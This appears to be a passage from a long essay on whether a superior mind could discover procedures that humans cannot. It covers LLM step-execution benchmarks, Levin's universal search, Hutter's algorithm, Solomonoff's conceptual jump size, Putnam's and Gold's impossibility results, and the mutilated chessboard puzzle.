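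Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, drew the same distinction between planning and execution, and tested execution alone. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then told them at every step which words to look up and add to a running total. If errors are independent, a model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that is 99.9% accurate has an even chance of finishing 693. GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. But models that answered without intermediate work became less accurate when their context contained their own earlier mistakes, so their errors were not independent.

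The remedy that Christiano had proposed for an unreliable clerk works on language models too. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, all 1,048,575 moves, using the small model gpt-4.1-mini. Each call to the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned a single move and the new position. The system discarded any answer that was too long or badly formatted, and repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead. If the model is right with probability p, the correct answer wins the vote with a probability of at least

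1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)³).

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, a wrong move wins the vote about once in a billion steps, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the run would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ chance of success.

Voting fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this in another of Apple's puzzles, in which two rows of checkers have to change places. Given the strategy, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 made almost no errors on most steps, but they were wrong more than half the time at a few positions. Typically, the model dropped or added a checker when copying a long row of identical ones. Having the models work several steps ahead and combining predictions that started from different positions raised GPT-5.2's success rate on a 323-move version to 80%.

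Newer models still have trouble with long tasks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (October 2026) tested models on 77 long computer tasks and concluded that execution over long stretches remains a central bottleneck. GPT-6 Astra did best, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second, completing 32 tasks. But nobody gave the models an algorithm for these tasks, so a failure could also come from choosing a bad approach.

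The Hanoi results show that a system can have an algorithm and be unable to follow it reliably, but they are much weaker evidence about discovery. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model that writes out the solution has probably recalled it from training. In the million-move run, the system executed the algorithm very well, but it had nothing to discover because people had chosen both the strategy and the division into single moves. Meyerson and colleagues say they supplied the strategy to separate execution from insight.

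### What "cannot find" means

The best answer to the objection is that finding a procedure is itself a computation. If all thinking is computation, then Karatsuba's brain was running some program during the week he found his method, and a person with enough paper could run that program too. So a universal computer could also discover procedures.

The critic can say that somebody must first find the program that makes discoveries. But this regress ends, because some such programs are easy to write. A crude search through every possible program, for example, is a loop a few lines long. Evolution also produced human brains without anyone supplying a design. So the critic must say more exactly what a human "cannot find".

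If the objection means that a human would never find the procedure, however long they searched, it is false for any problem that has a solution and a checker. The owner of the Dark Lord's computer could type in the loop that checks each candidate and wait, and on a machine that fast the wait might be short. The remaining difficulty is writing the checker. A checker for the factors of a number is easy to write, but a program that recognises a good plan for supplying bananas would have to predict the plan's effects in the world.

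A human might also find the right procedure without being able to tell that it is right. An unsettled yes-or-no question is the extreme case, since anyone can write down both possible answers without knowing which is correct. Without a way to check candidates, a longer search only produces more of them. A superior mind could judge candidates better, but it would also face questions that no program can settle in general.

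The claim might instead be that a human could not find the procedure in time to use it. Bostrom needs only this, since his definition covers only what people can't do in practice. He expects a superintelligence of any one form to be able to develop the others eventually, so in the long run they could all do the same things. A defender of the universality argument can call this a difference of speed, as with Christiano's two programs for cutting a network, but on real hardware it can mean trying the right idea among the first hundred rather than after 10⁵⁰ others.

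## Discovery as a search that any computer can run

A computer that tries every possible program one after another will eventually get stuck on one that never stops. Because no program can solve the halting problem, nobody can weed out all such programs in advance. In the early 1970s the Soviet mathematician Leonid Levin avoided this problem with universal search, which runs all programs in parallel, gives shorter ones more time, and stops as soon as an output passes the checker. Any universal computer can run it on any problem that has a checker, though some problems lack one. Levin also put a limit on how long the search takes, so the two sides can argue about how much computation discovery takes instead of whether a computer can do it at all.

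Levin belonged to the circle around Kolmogorov, whose conjecture about multiplication Karatsuba had disproved. He recalls the episode in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem...* (2022) as a sign that common sense is a poor guide to how hard a problem is. Kolmogorov found universal search too abstract and preferred another of Levin's results, that certain search problems are as hard as any search problem can be. Levin spent years trying to extend that result to better-known problems, until he got into trouble with the authorities and friends advised him to publish what he had while he still could. *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) states both results in two pages, with the theorem about universal search at the end, without proof.

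### Running every program at once

The search runs in phases. In a version that Hutter (2002) describes in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, phase i runs every program of up to about i bits and gives a program of n bits 2ⁱ⁻ⁿ steps. The checker tests each program's output. If nothing passes, the next phase doubles the steps for each program and adds programs one bit longer.

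| Phase | 1-bit programs | 2-bit programs | 3-bit programs | 4-bit programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 step | – | – | – |
| 2 | 2 steps | 1 step | – | – |
| 3 | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step | – |
| 4 | 8 steps | 4 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |

Each program's time limit keeps doubling, so a slow program that does stop will eventually get enough time to finish. A program that never stops uses up its limit in every phase but does not otherwise delay the search.

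The number of steps in a phase depends on how the programs are written. Suppose no program is the beginning of a longer one, which a suitable programming language can ensure. If someone writes a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular n-bit program is 1/2ⁿ. A run of tosses can produce only one program, so the chances of all the programs add up to at most 1. In phase i, each program gets 2ⁱ steps multiplied by its chance, so all of them together get at most 2ⁱ steps.

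Now suppose that some program of n bits prints a solution, and that running it and checking the output takes t steps. It succeeds in the first phase that gives it at least t steps. The phase before gave it fewer than t, so this one gives it fewer than 2t, which means that 2ⁱ is less than 2 × 2ⁿ × t. (If the program succeeds the first time it runs, 2ⁱ is smaller still.) All the phases so far have taken at most 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 2ⁱ steps, which is less than twice 2ⁱ. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

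4 × 2ⁿ × t steps.

The search doesn't require n or t in advance. For example, a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps succeeds in phase 30, where its limit is 1,024. By then the search has used at most 2.1 billion steps, which takes about two seconds at a billion steps a second. A 60-bit program with the same running time could take 75,000 years to find.

A program's length and running time trade off against each other. Suppose the problem is to factor the product of two 100-digit primes. A program that prints one of them needs about 332 bits to store it. A program that divides by 2, 3, 4 and so on is much shorter, but it may need around 10¹⁰⁰ divisions, or about 2³³². Universal search gives an extra bit of length the same weight as a doubling of running time, so it finds the two programs at about the same time. It finds a cleverer factoring method earlier only if that method saves more doublings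 than it adds bits.

Levin points out that this assigns a difficulty to single problems, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, as well as to families of problems. He adds that a short proof can be harder to find than a long one, because a short program may generate the long one quickly. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) makes a related distinction between how hard it is to find a policy for a task and how much computation the task requires. The two differ for Karatsuba's method, which is fast to run but went undiscovered for a long time.

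### Hutter's factor of five

Universal search needs a quick way to check each answer, which some problems lack. Marcus Hutter gave the example of multiplying two matrices, or square tables of numbers, where checking the result took about as long as computing it. He proposed an algorithm that searches through proofs as well as programs. The user gives it a program that solves the problem correctly but perhaps slowly, or just an exact specification, and it looks for a faster program.

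The algorithm does three jobs in parallel. It spends 10% of its time searching all possible proofs for ones showing that some other program always gives the right result within a stated time. It spends another 10% calculating those time limits for the given input. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the shortest time limit found so far, first for 1 step, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on, and switches programs whenever it finds one with a shorter limit.

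If some program provably solves the problem in at most t steps, Hutter's algorithm solves it in at most

5 × t + d × (the time needed to calculate t) + c steps,

where d and c depend on the program but not on the input. The 5 comes from the schedule. Restarting with twice the time can waste up to three quarters of the steps, so a program that needs t steps may use up 4t. These steps get only 80% of the computer's time, and 4t divided by 0.8 is 5t.

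If somebody had given this algorithm the school method of multiplication in 1955, it would have come within a factor of five of Karatsuba's speed on long enough numbers, without help from a mathematician. But the numbers would have to be extremely long, because c roughly doubles with every bit in the proof that the faster program is correct. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, c is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous".

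He also notes that the proof search doesn't depend on the input, so a computer that saves its progress spends the time c only once. In effect, c is the time it takes to discover the method, and the factor of five applies to executing it. Computer scientists often ignore a one-time delay because it matters less as inputs grow, but for someone who doesn't have the method yet, it is nearly all of the computing time.

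The algorithm ignores any program that lacks a proof, even if the program is correct and fast. Hutter included this restriction because some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, another is much faster on nearly all inputs. He also writes that his theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems.

### What a missing bit costs

Suppose a solver is missing a certain number of bits of a solution and can produce and check a billion candidates a second. Each missing bit doubles the number of candidates. The table shows how long it would take to try them all, for this solver and for one with a computer a million times faster.

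| Missing bits | Candidates | At 10⁹ a second | At 10¹⁵ a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | 1 millisecond |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 19 minutes |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years | 38 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹³ years | 40 million years |

A million is about 2²⁰, so a computer that is a million times faster makes up for only 20 missing bits. Another million-fold speedup would make up for 20 more.

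A solver can need far fewer tries if it can check its progress. Suppose a 100-bit solution consists of ten parts of 10 bits each, like a lock with ten dials, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right position. The solver needs at most 1,024 tries for each part and 10,240 altogether, which take about a hundredth of a millisecond. If the lock gives no sign until all ten dials are right, the solver may need 2¹⁰⁰ tries to find a solution of the same length. Real insights may not divide into parts that can be checked separately.

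The choice of representation can also reduce the number of missing bits. Dividing 9,991 by each prime in turn finds a factor on the twenty-fifth try. Another method treats the number as a difference of two squares and adds 1, 4, 9 and so on until the sum is a square, which takes three tries (9,992, 9,995 and 10,000). This method works well here because the factors, 97 and 103, are close together, but for most numbers it would be worse than dividing by primes. Levin makes the same point about programming languages, where every unnecessary bit that a language adds to a program doubles the length of the search.

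### Guidance

Blind search treats all programs of the same length alike, whereas a person usually has some idea of where to look. Suppose a solver gives each candidate program a probability of being right, and gives the correct one the probability q. If it picks candidates at random according to these probabilities, it needs 1/q tries on average. If it tries them in order from most to least probable, it needs at most 1/q tries, because the probabilities add up to at most 1 and so at most 1/q candidates can have a probability of q or higher.

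Guidance is whatever makes a solver try the right idea earlier than blind search would. Blind search gives a 100-bit program a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. A solver that gives it 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, has 60 bits of guidance and 40 missing bits. Even at those odds, the search takes 18 minutes instead of 4 × 10¹³ years.

Universal search can use these probabilities in place of program length. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* describes phases in which each program gets 2ⁱ steps multiplied by its probability. The calculation above then gives a limit of 4 × t/q steps. Language models can supply such probabilities, because they assign a probability to each possible next piece of text and so to a whole program. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) argues that learning a distribution over programs was mostly an academic idea for decades, and that large models can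 now effectively encode one.

Guidance can also mislead. A solver that gives the right program a lower probability than blind search does will take longer to find it, and one that gives it zero probability will never find it. Someone fully convinced that multiplication must take n² steps would not have looked for Karatsuba's method. A solver can limit this risk by splitting its time equally between guided and blind search, which takes at most twice as long as the faster of the two would alone.

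Suppose one solver tries a billion candidates a second and is missing 40 bits of guidance, while another is a million times faster but is missing 80 bits. The slower solver finishes within about 18 minutes, and the faster one may need 38 years. The faster solver would need another millionfold increase in speed to match the slower one's time.

These numbers are easy to calculate in an invented example, but nobody can measure q for a real mathematician. If a solver succeeds on its hundredth try, its guidance was probably good, but we couldn't say how many bits of guidance it had without a list of every idea it might have tried.

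### Conceptual jump size

Some ideas take much longer to test than others, so counting tries doesn't measure how long a search takes. Ray Solomonoff, who invented the mathematical theory of prediction behind much of this work, explained how to account for this in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper from the mid-1980s. He imagined a gambling house where every bet has the same prize, but prices and odds vary. A gambler who wants to win as cheaply as possible should always take the bet with the best chance per dollar. A solver spends time instead of dollars, so it should try an idea that has a 5% chance of working and takes an hour to test before one that has a 10% chance and takes ten hours.

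This amounts to trying the ideas with the smallest t/q first, where t is the time an idea takes to produce and test. Solomonoff called this ratio the conceptual jump size. According to Grace Solomonoff's *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, he had used it as a rough estimate of how long a search would take before he met Levin, but had no proof that any search could achieve it. Universal search achieves it to within a small factor, which Solomonoff gives as 2, though it can rise to 4 if the last doubling overshoots.

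The search gets shorter when faster hardware reduces t or better knowledge increases q. In *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, Solomonoff works through a case where testing takes a millionth of a second and the solution has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The search then takes about 10¹⁰ seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine has given shorter codes to the steps its earlier solutions had in common, and can therefore write the new solution in half as many bits, the probability rises to the square root of 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻⁸, and the search takes 100 seconds. Without learning, a computer would have to be 100 million times faster to finish in the same time. Solomonoff thought that codes of half the length were realistic, but he was guessing from how well ordinary compression programs shorten computer code.

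His earlier paper gives a small example of such learning. A machine is given problems such as "35, 41, +" with their answers, here 76, and has to find a program that produces the answer from the problem. It can use seven symbols, three for the items in the problem and four for arithmetic operations. The right program is "first item, second item, add". If all the symbols are equally likely, this program has a probability of 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7, or 1 in 343. After many examples, the machine has learned that programs almost always begin with the first item and then the second, and that the sign in the problem predicts the operation. The probability of the right program is then close to 1, and the search takes one or two tries instead of 343.

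Solomonoff wanted to train machines on a series of problems in which each jump was small enough to manage. A trainer who knows a solution can look up the probability the machine assigns to it and calculate the jump size before the machine starts. If the jump is too large, the trainer can add easier problems in between. Solomonoff warned against using parallel hardware to push poorly trained machines through difficult problems, because any success would be "more a tribute to progress in hardware design" than to an understanding of learning.

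The trainer in this scheme has already made the discoveries. Alex Solomonoff raised this problem in a passage in Grace Solomonoff's notes, asking how a machine could learn things that nobody knows. He suggested running short searches on every available piece of data and using any regularities they found as the training series. He expected this to be very slow, since the machine would also have to search for a good way to divide the data.

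### Heuristic search

Ray Solomonoff attended the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, recounts that the best-known work reported there was the Logic Theorist, a theorem-proving program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. They followed it a year later with the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work. A heuristic search uses these rules to decide which possible states of a problem, such as the positions in a puzzle, to examine first and which to skip.

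The General Problem Solver compared the current state with the goal, picked an important difference between them, and looked for a move that would reduce it. If something blocked the move, clearing the obstacle became the next goal. In the Tower of Hanoi, the most important difference is that the largest disk is on the wrong peg, and clearing the smaller disks out of its way leads to the standard algorithm. Ten disks can stand in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 positions, and a blind search might examine most of them. A solver that follows this rule goes straight to the goal in 1,023 moves. But people had to tell the program which differences mattered most, so they supplied much of the guidance.

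A heuristic that excludes some states from a search may exclude the only route to the solution. Solomonoff proposed avoiding this by turning heuristics into probabilities. His planning module estimates how likely each of several approaches is to solve a problem fastest. The approaches include splitting the problem into parts, restating it, and passing it to an algebra routine. Unpromising approaches get less time, but still get some.

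### What this concedes to each side

Critics of the universality argument object that a person can't run a superior mind's program without first finding it. Universal search answers this objection for any problem with a checker. It runs every program, including the superior mind's, so if that program has n bits, the search takes at most 4 × 2ⁿ times as long as the mind would. A person with a pencil could carry out the search, given enough paper and time. This result is stronger than Turing's because it covers finding a solution as well as executing a known procedure. It also doesn't depend on Deutsch's claim that people can create every explanation. But the person might not understand what the search found.

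The critics can accept all of this and still object that 2ⁿ is too large. If the superior mind's program fits into one megabyte, or eight million bits, 2ⁿ has about 2.4 million digits. Some shorter program might solve the problem sooner, but nothing guarantees that one exists. The defender can still call this a difference in speed, but nobody could build a computer fast enough to make up for it. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares a human in this position to an ant with galaxies of notebooks and billions of years to fill them. The ant might eventually work out human civilization, but no such ant will ever exist, and it isn't clear how it would know how to use the notebooks.

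The same essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says a superior mind would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that humans got from evolution. It would not have to solve every hard search problem quickly, which may be impossible for any computer. A mind with 30 more bits of guidance than ours would need about a billionth as many tries, even if it thought no faster.

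This leaves open how much human guidance could be improved on. Levin believes it is already very good. He argues that our brains evolved for jumping in trees, yet people have proved Fermat's last theorem, so we must have an efficient and fairly universal method of guessing. He also notices that people largely agree on which ideas are neat or cumbersome, as they might if they shared a language that wastes few bits. This is good evidence that humans do far better than blind search. But some of the guidance may come from outside the brain, because, as Levin says, such proofs are the work of many minds with a huge number of papers to draw on.

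Levin also asks whether some search algorithm could be so good that no other beats it by a factor of ten on more than a finite number of problems. Nobody knows. If one exists and human thinking comes close to it, the universality argument is nearly right about guidance as well as computation, at least in the long run. But people face only a finite number of problems, and on those another program could beat such an algorithm by an enormous factor, for example by already containing the answers.

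## Why no method can discover everything

Universal search stops when an output passes the checker, but many discovery problems have no checker. An astronomer who has recorded a planet's position every night for a year wants a rule that also gives next year's positions. The records can refute a rule but can't prove it, because many rules fit the same records and predict different positions for next year. For example, the bits 0, 1, 0, 1 fit both "keep alternating" and "print 0, 1, 0, 1 and then 0 forever".

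In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that no single program can learn every computable pattern from data. Discovery differs in this way from execution, since a single universal computer can execute every algorithm.

### Putnam's argument

A computable predictor is a program that reads the bits of a sequence so far and always stops with a guess at the next one. For any such predictor M, another program can generate a sequence by running M before each bit and writing the opposite of its guess. The sequence is computable because a program generates it, and M is wrong about every bit. Every computable predictor therefore fails completely on some computable sequence.

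Suppose M predicts that each bit will repeat the last one, and its first prediction is 1. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of M's prediction, so the sequence starts with 0 and then alternates: 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Turing's first example machine prints this sequence using a table of four conditions. A universal computer given that table can produce the sequence forever, while M, which is given only the earlier bits, predicts every bit wrong.

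A better predictor would notice the alternation, but it would fail on a different sequence:

| Predictor (opening guess 1) | Sequence on which it is always wrong |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last bit | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 … |
| Change the last bit | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 … |
| Follow whichever of these rules has been right more often, or repeat if they are level | 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 … |

The combined rule learns both of the sequences above it after a mistake or two, but it never learns the sequence built to defeat it. Adding a rule for that sequence would produce a new predictor that fails on another one. Having M assign probabilities to the next bit doesn't help either. The sequence can always continue with the bit M gives the lower probability, so M never gives the actual next bit more than an even chance.

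Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define a formula for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to Sterkenburg's *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (2018), Putnam thought such a formula would amount to a design for the cleverest possible learning machine. He considered the implication absurd: "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)".

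Putnam preferred a method closer to what scientists do, which is to propose hypotheses and rely on the earliest one that still fits all the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, this method will eventually settle on it. A clerk could execute the method, but someone has to discover the hypotheses outside it, because no program can list all the computable ones without including some that never give an answer. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam's method is no better off than Carnap's, because both can learn any computable hypothesis they are given but cannot supply them all.

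### Why execution has a universal machine

Doing the opposite might also seem to rule out Turing's universal machine. We can number all the programs that take a whole number as input, and write a new program that, given n, runs program n on n and adds 1 to the answer. The new program must be on the list, say at number 500. Given 500, it would have to return one more than its own answer.

This would be a contradiction if program 500 gave an answer, but it never does, because each run of the program starts another. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that this is how a universal machine can exist for programs in general, but not for just the programs that always answer. A predictor can't avoid the contradiction by running forever, because it has to guess before the next bit arrives.

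### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964 Solomonoff described a predictor that learns every computable pattern. It combines the predictions of all programs, initially giving shorter programs more weight, then shifts weight towards those that predict well.

A small version with 1,024 predictors, all given the same starting weight, shows why this works. The mixture gives any sequence at least 1/1,024 of the probability that the best predictor gives it. Suppose a predictor loses one bit when it gave the actual outcome a probability of 1/2, two bits for 1/4, and so on. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the mixture loses at most 10 bits more than the best predictor, however long the sequence is. So someone who already has a list containing a good predictor can do nearly as well as that predictor without knowing which one it is.

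The full version of Solomonoff's predictor includes every program, and some run forever without producing the next bit. No computer can run it exactly, which is the only reason it escapes Putnam's argument. A computer can approximate the ideal prediction ever more closely, but nobody can tell how close it has come. Sterkenburg points out that anyone using the predictor has to decide when to stop calculating. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

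Sterkenburg shows that no method is at least as good as all the others, even when the methods include predictors that a computer can only approximate. This larger class of methods allows a larger class of sequences, and Putnam's construction works again inside it. The same result holds at every level if we enlarge the class further by giving the predictors answers that no computer could work out.

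### Gold's theorem

A scientist may want to name the rule behind the data as well as predict the next observation. In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked which functions a machine can identify from examples, a question that *Formal Learning Theory Kernel* calls the oldest open research programme in its field. The learner reads the values f(0), f(1), f(2), ... and names a program after each one. It identifies the function in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the same correct program. The learner needn't know when it has reached this point and may make any number of mistakes beforehand.

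Even by this generous standard, no computable learner identifies every computable function. Suppose one did, and give it the first few values of a function. It names some program e. Continuing those values with 0s forever or with 1s forever gives two different computable functions, and the learner must eventually settle on a correct program for each. These programs must differ, so at least one of them isn't e, and on that continuation the learner would eventually switch from e to another program.

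We can find a point where the learner changes its answer by trying longer and longer runs of 0s and of 1s until one of them causes a change. We keep those values and start again from there. Repeating this forever produces a computable function on which the learner never stops changing its answer, so the learner does not identify every computable function.

Narrower classes of functions can be learned. If the function is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, such as 3n² + 5, the learner can go through a list of all such polynomials and name the first that fits the values seen so far. Each wrong polynomial earlier in the list eventually fails to match some value, so the learner reaches the right one and stays there. The same method works for any class of functions that a program can list, including all those computable within a fixed time limit. It doesn't work for the class of all computable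 functions, because any program that lists them all also lists programs that run forever on some inputs.

Gold also studied learners who hear correct sentences of a language but are never told which sentences are incorrect. According to Chater and Vitányi, many cognitive scientists took his results to mean that children need innate constraints to learn a language, though Johnson (2004) notes that views differ about exactly what Gold proved. Children only have to learn the languages people speak, so a learner that would fail on most conceivable grammars might still learn those languages very well.

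### How complex a predictor must be

Putnam's argument shows that every predictor misses something, but not how much. Shane Legg gave one answer in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He measured the complexity of a sequence as the length of the shortest program that prints it, and proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself be about n bits long.

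The proof is short. A program can generate the sequence that defeats a predictor by running the predictor and swapping 0 and 1 in each prediction. The swap adds only a short instruction, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. But if the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence that defeats it must have a complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must therefore be at least n bits minus the length of the swap instruction.

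Short predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that ends in an unbroken run of 0s, however complicated its beginning. But no short predictor can learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

About n bits are also enough. Legg describes a predictor that runs every program of up to n bits and stores how many of them go on printing forever, a number that takes about n bits to write down. It waits until that many programs have printed far enough, ignores the rest, and predicts using one that matches the data. No program can calculate the number for every n, since that would solve the halting problem, and the predictor can't learn it from the sequence.

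Another of Legg's results is more favourable to the universality argument. One short predictor eventually learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once n is large enough. That covers almost any sequence someone could calculate in practice. But the predictor guesses the bit after the first n by running every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. Guessing the 41st bit could take 2⁸² steps, or about 150 million years at a billion steps a second.

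### Certifying what a search has found

A search may find a program that has predicted a million bits correctly, but no general method can certify that such a program will always be right. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any property of what programs do, no algorithm can decide which programs have it, unless all programs have it or none do.

The reason is again the halting problem. Suppose a certifier program could tell whether any given program correctly predicts the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. For any program H, we can write a new program that runs H, ignores the result, and then predicts alternating bits. The new program predicts correctly if H stops and never predicts anything if H runs forever. The certifier could therefore decide whether any program stops, which no program can do.

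Rice's theorem rules out a method that can verify the correctness of every program, but people can still prove that many particular programs are correct. A few lines of algebra prove that Karatsuba's method always gives the right product. Hutter's algorithm relies on proofs of this kind.

Legg shows that very general predictors are among the programs that lack proofs. In any consistent formal system, once n exceeds some limit, there is no proof that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. If such proofs existed, a short program could search for one and print the predictor it was about. That program would be a short description of the predictor, but a predictor that general can't have a short description. Legg puts the limit at around 1,000 bits, or roughly two lines of text. Caro (2021), in *Undecidability of Learnability*, proved a related result, that for several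 standard kinds of machine learning no general procedure can determine whether a proposed model is able to learn.

Universal search avoids these problems because its checker examines a single output. Multiplying 97 by 103 confirms that they are factors of 9,991, regardless of which program produced them or what it would do with other numbers. Universal search could also look for a program that prints the first million bits of a sequence, and a checker could test those bits. But infinitely many programs would pass, and they would not all print the same next bit.

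### The dispute over a logic of discovery

Well before Putnam's proof, philosophers doubted that discovery could follow rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* quotes William Whewell, who wrote in 1840 that "no maxims can be given which inevitably lead to discovery". In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper held that logic applies only to testing theories, and left psychology to explain how new ideas occur.

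Carl Hempel took a similar view in *Philosophy of Natural Science* (1966). A mechanical rule for discovery would have to lead from data to theory in a fixed series of steps, as the routine for multiplication leads to a product. He thought no general rule could do this, because theories use concepts, such as atoms, that don't appear in the data they explain.

Simon (1973) argued in *Does Scientific Discovery Have a Logic?* that discovering a law means finding a pattern in the data already observed, which allows a shorter description of them. For example, the letters ABMCDMEFMGHM can be described as "the next two letters of the alphabet, then M", repeated. Whether the pattern will continue is left to later tests. Mabsout (2015) writes in *Abduction and economics* that Simon wanted a theory that would help scientists "to proceed rationally and efficiently" in making discoveries.

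Simon and his colleagues later wrote a series of programs called BACON to show how this could work. Downes, in *Herbert Simon's Computational Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes one of their rules, which is to consider the ratio of two quantities when they increase together. Another rule is to consider the product when one increases as the other decreases. These two are enough to lead from the distances D of the planets and the times P they take to circle the sun to Kepler's third law:

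| Planet | D (Earth = 1) | P (years) | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P increase together, so the program tries D/P. This ratio decreases as D increases, so the program multiplies it by D and gets D²/P. D²/P increases as D/P decreases, so the program multiplies those two and finds that the product, D³/P², is the same for every planet.

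The program needed only three steps because people had already chosen the planets, selected distance and time as the quantities to compare, and supplied accurate figures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticizes such programs in general because they couldn't determine on their own which data were relevant or what form of law to look for. BACON is a weak reply to Hempel because every concept in its law was built from the data.

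Popper and Simon disagree less than their titles suggest, because a logic of discovery can mean two things. One is a mechanical method that finds every computable pattern, which Putnam and Gold proved doesn't exist. The other is a set of rules that make some ways of searching better than others, and the General Problem Solver had such rules in the 1950s. Simon's definition also avoids Putnam's argument, because a pattern in data already observed can be checked. Anyone can test whether a description reproduces the data and is shorter than the data, although no algorithm can tell in general whether it is the shortest possible.

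### A ladder without a top

Deutsch's explanatory universality depends on a threshold above which all minds can discover the same things, but no computable learner can reach such a threshold when learning from data. The universality argument assumes that thinking is computation, so a person predicting a stream of bits, even with unlimited time and paper, is a computable predictor. There is therefore some computable sequence that the person would never learn to predict. This holds even if people invent new methods as they go, because the whole process, including the inventing, is still computable. The same is true of a community of scientists who share their notes.

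Deutsch could reply that prediction isn't explanation, and that the person would understand the sequence if someone explained how it was made. This is true, but then someone else has made the discovery. Deutsch could also say that a person who wrote out every program in turn would eventually write the right one. They would, but they could never come to rely on it, because then their predictions would be right, and the sequence is constructed to make them wrong.

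The same theorems apply to a superior mind. If it is a computation, some computable sequence makes every one of its predictions wrong, and that sequence is barely more complex than the mind. Two predictors may each learn things the other can't, as when one follows the rule "repeat" and the other follows "change". They can be combined into a third that learns everything either of them could, by following whichever has made fewer mistakes so far, but it will miss something too. So a better learner than humans, or than any given machine, is always possible.

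This doesn't show how much room for improvement there is on problems that people care about. The sequence that defeats M is constructed from M, and we have no reason to think that natural events systematically go against our predictions. Putnam gave an example of a law in which the red objects in a row are those at prime-numbered positions. Carnap similarly objected that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, but Putnam thought that existing scientific methods could establish it.

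If the laws of nature are few and simple enough, very different learners might all find them. Deutsch's threshold could then hold for our world, although it fails for computable patterns in general. Sterkenburg argues that every learner we can actually build needs assumptions that suit only some data. Putnam's theorem doesn't show whether human assumptions suit the world better or worse than another mind's.

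An opponent, unlike nature, may have a reason to do the opposite of what we expect. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. If the second player can run a copy of the first player's program before each round, the second player can use Putnam's construction to win every time. The first player's best defence is to toss the coin and lose only half the rounds on average.

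## Whether insight comes in one jump or many small steps

Making a discovery takes far less work if the solver can reach the idea in small steps and check each one, just as a lock with ten dials is far easier to open if each dial can be checked separately. Psychologists and computer scientists have both studied this with a chessboard puzzle that has a very short solution, which people rarely find without help.

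### The mutilated chessboard

The philosopher Max Black posed this puzzle in 1946. Someone removes two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, cover them all?

Most people start by placing dominoes on the damaged board. An intact board can be covered in 12,988,816 ways, so a few dozen failed attempts on the damaged one don't prove that it can't be covered. The solution is to think about the colours. Neighbouring squares differ in colour, so each domino covers one white square and one black one, and 31 dominoes cover 31 of each. Opposite corners have the same colour. If both missing corners are white, 30 white squares and 32 black ones remain, so the dominoes cannot cover the board.

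The proof needs no knowledge beyond counting. The hard part is changing the representation from the positions of 31 dominoes to a pair of numbers.

Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon's *In Search of Insight* (1990) examines how people make this change. Kaplan and Simon gave each of four groups a different board: one blank, one with coloured squares, one with the words "black" and "pink" on alternate squares, and one with "bread" and "butter" instead. People with the bread-and-butter board solved the puzzle about twice as fast as people with the blank one, and needed about one hint on average, compared with about three. The other two groups came in between.

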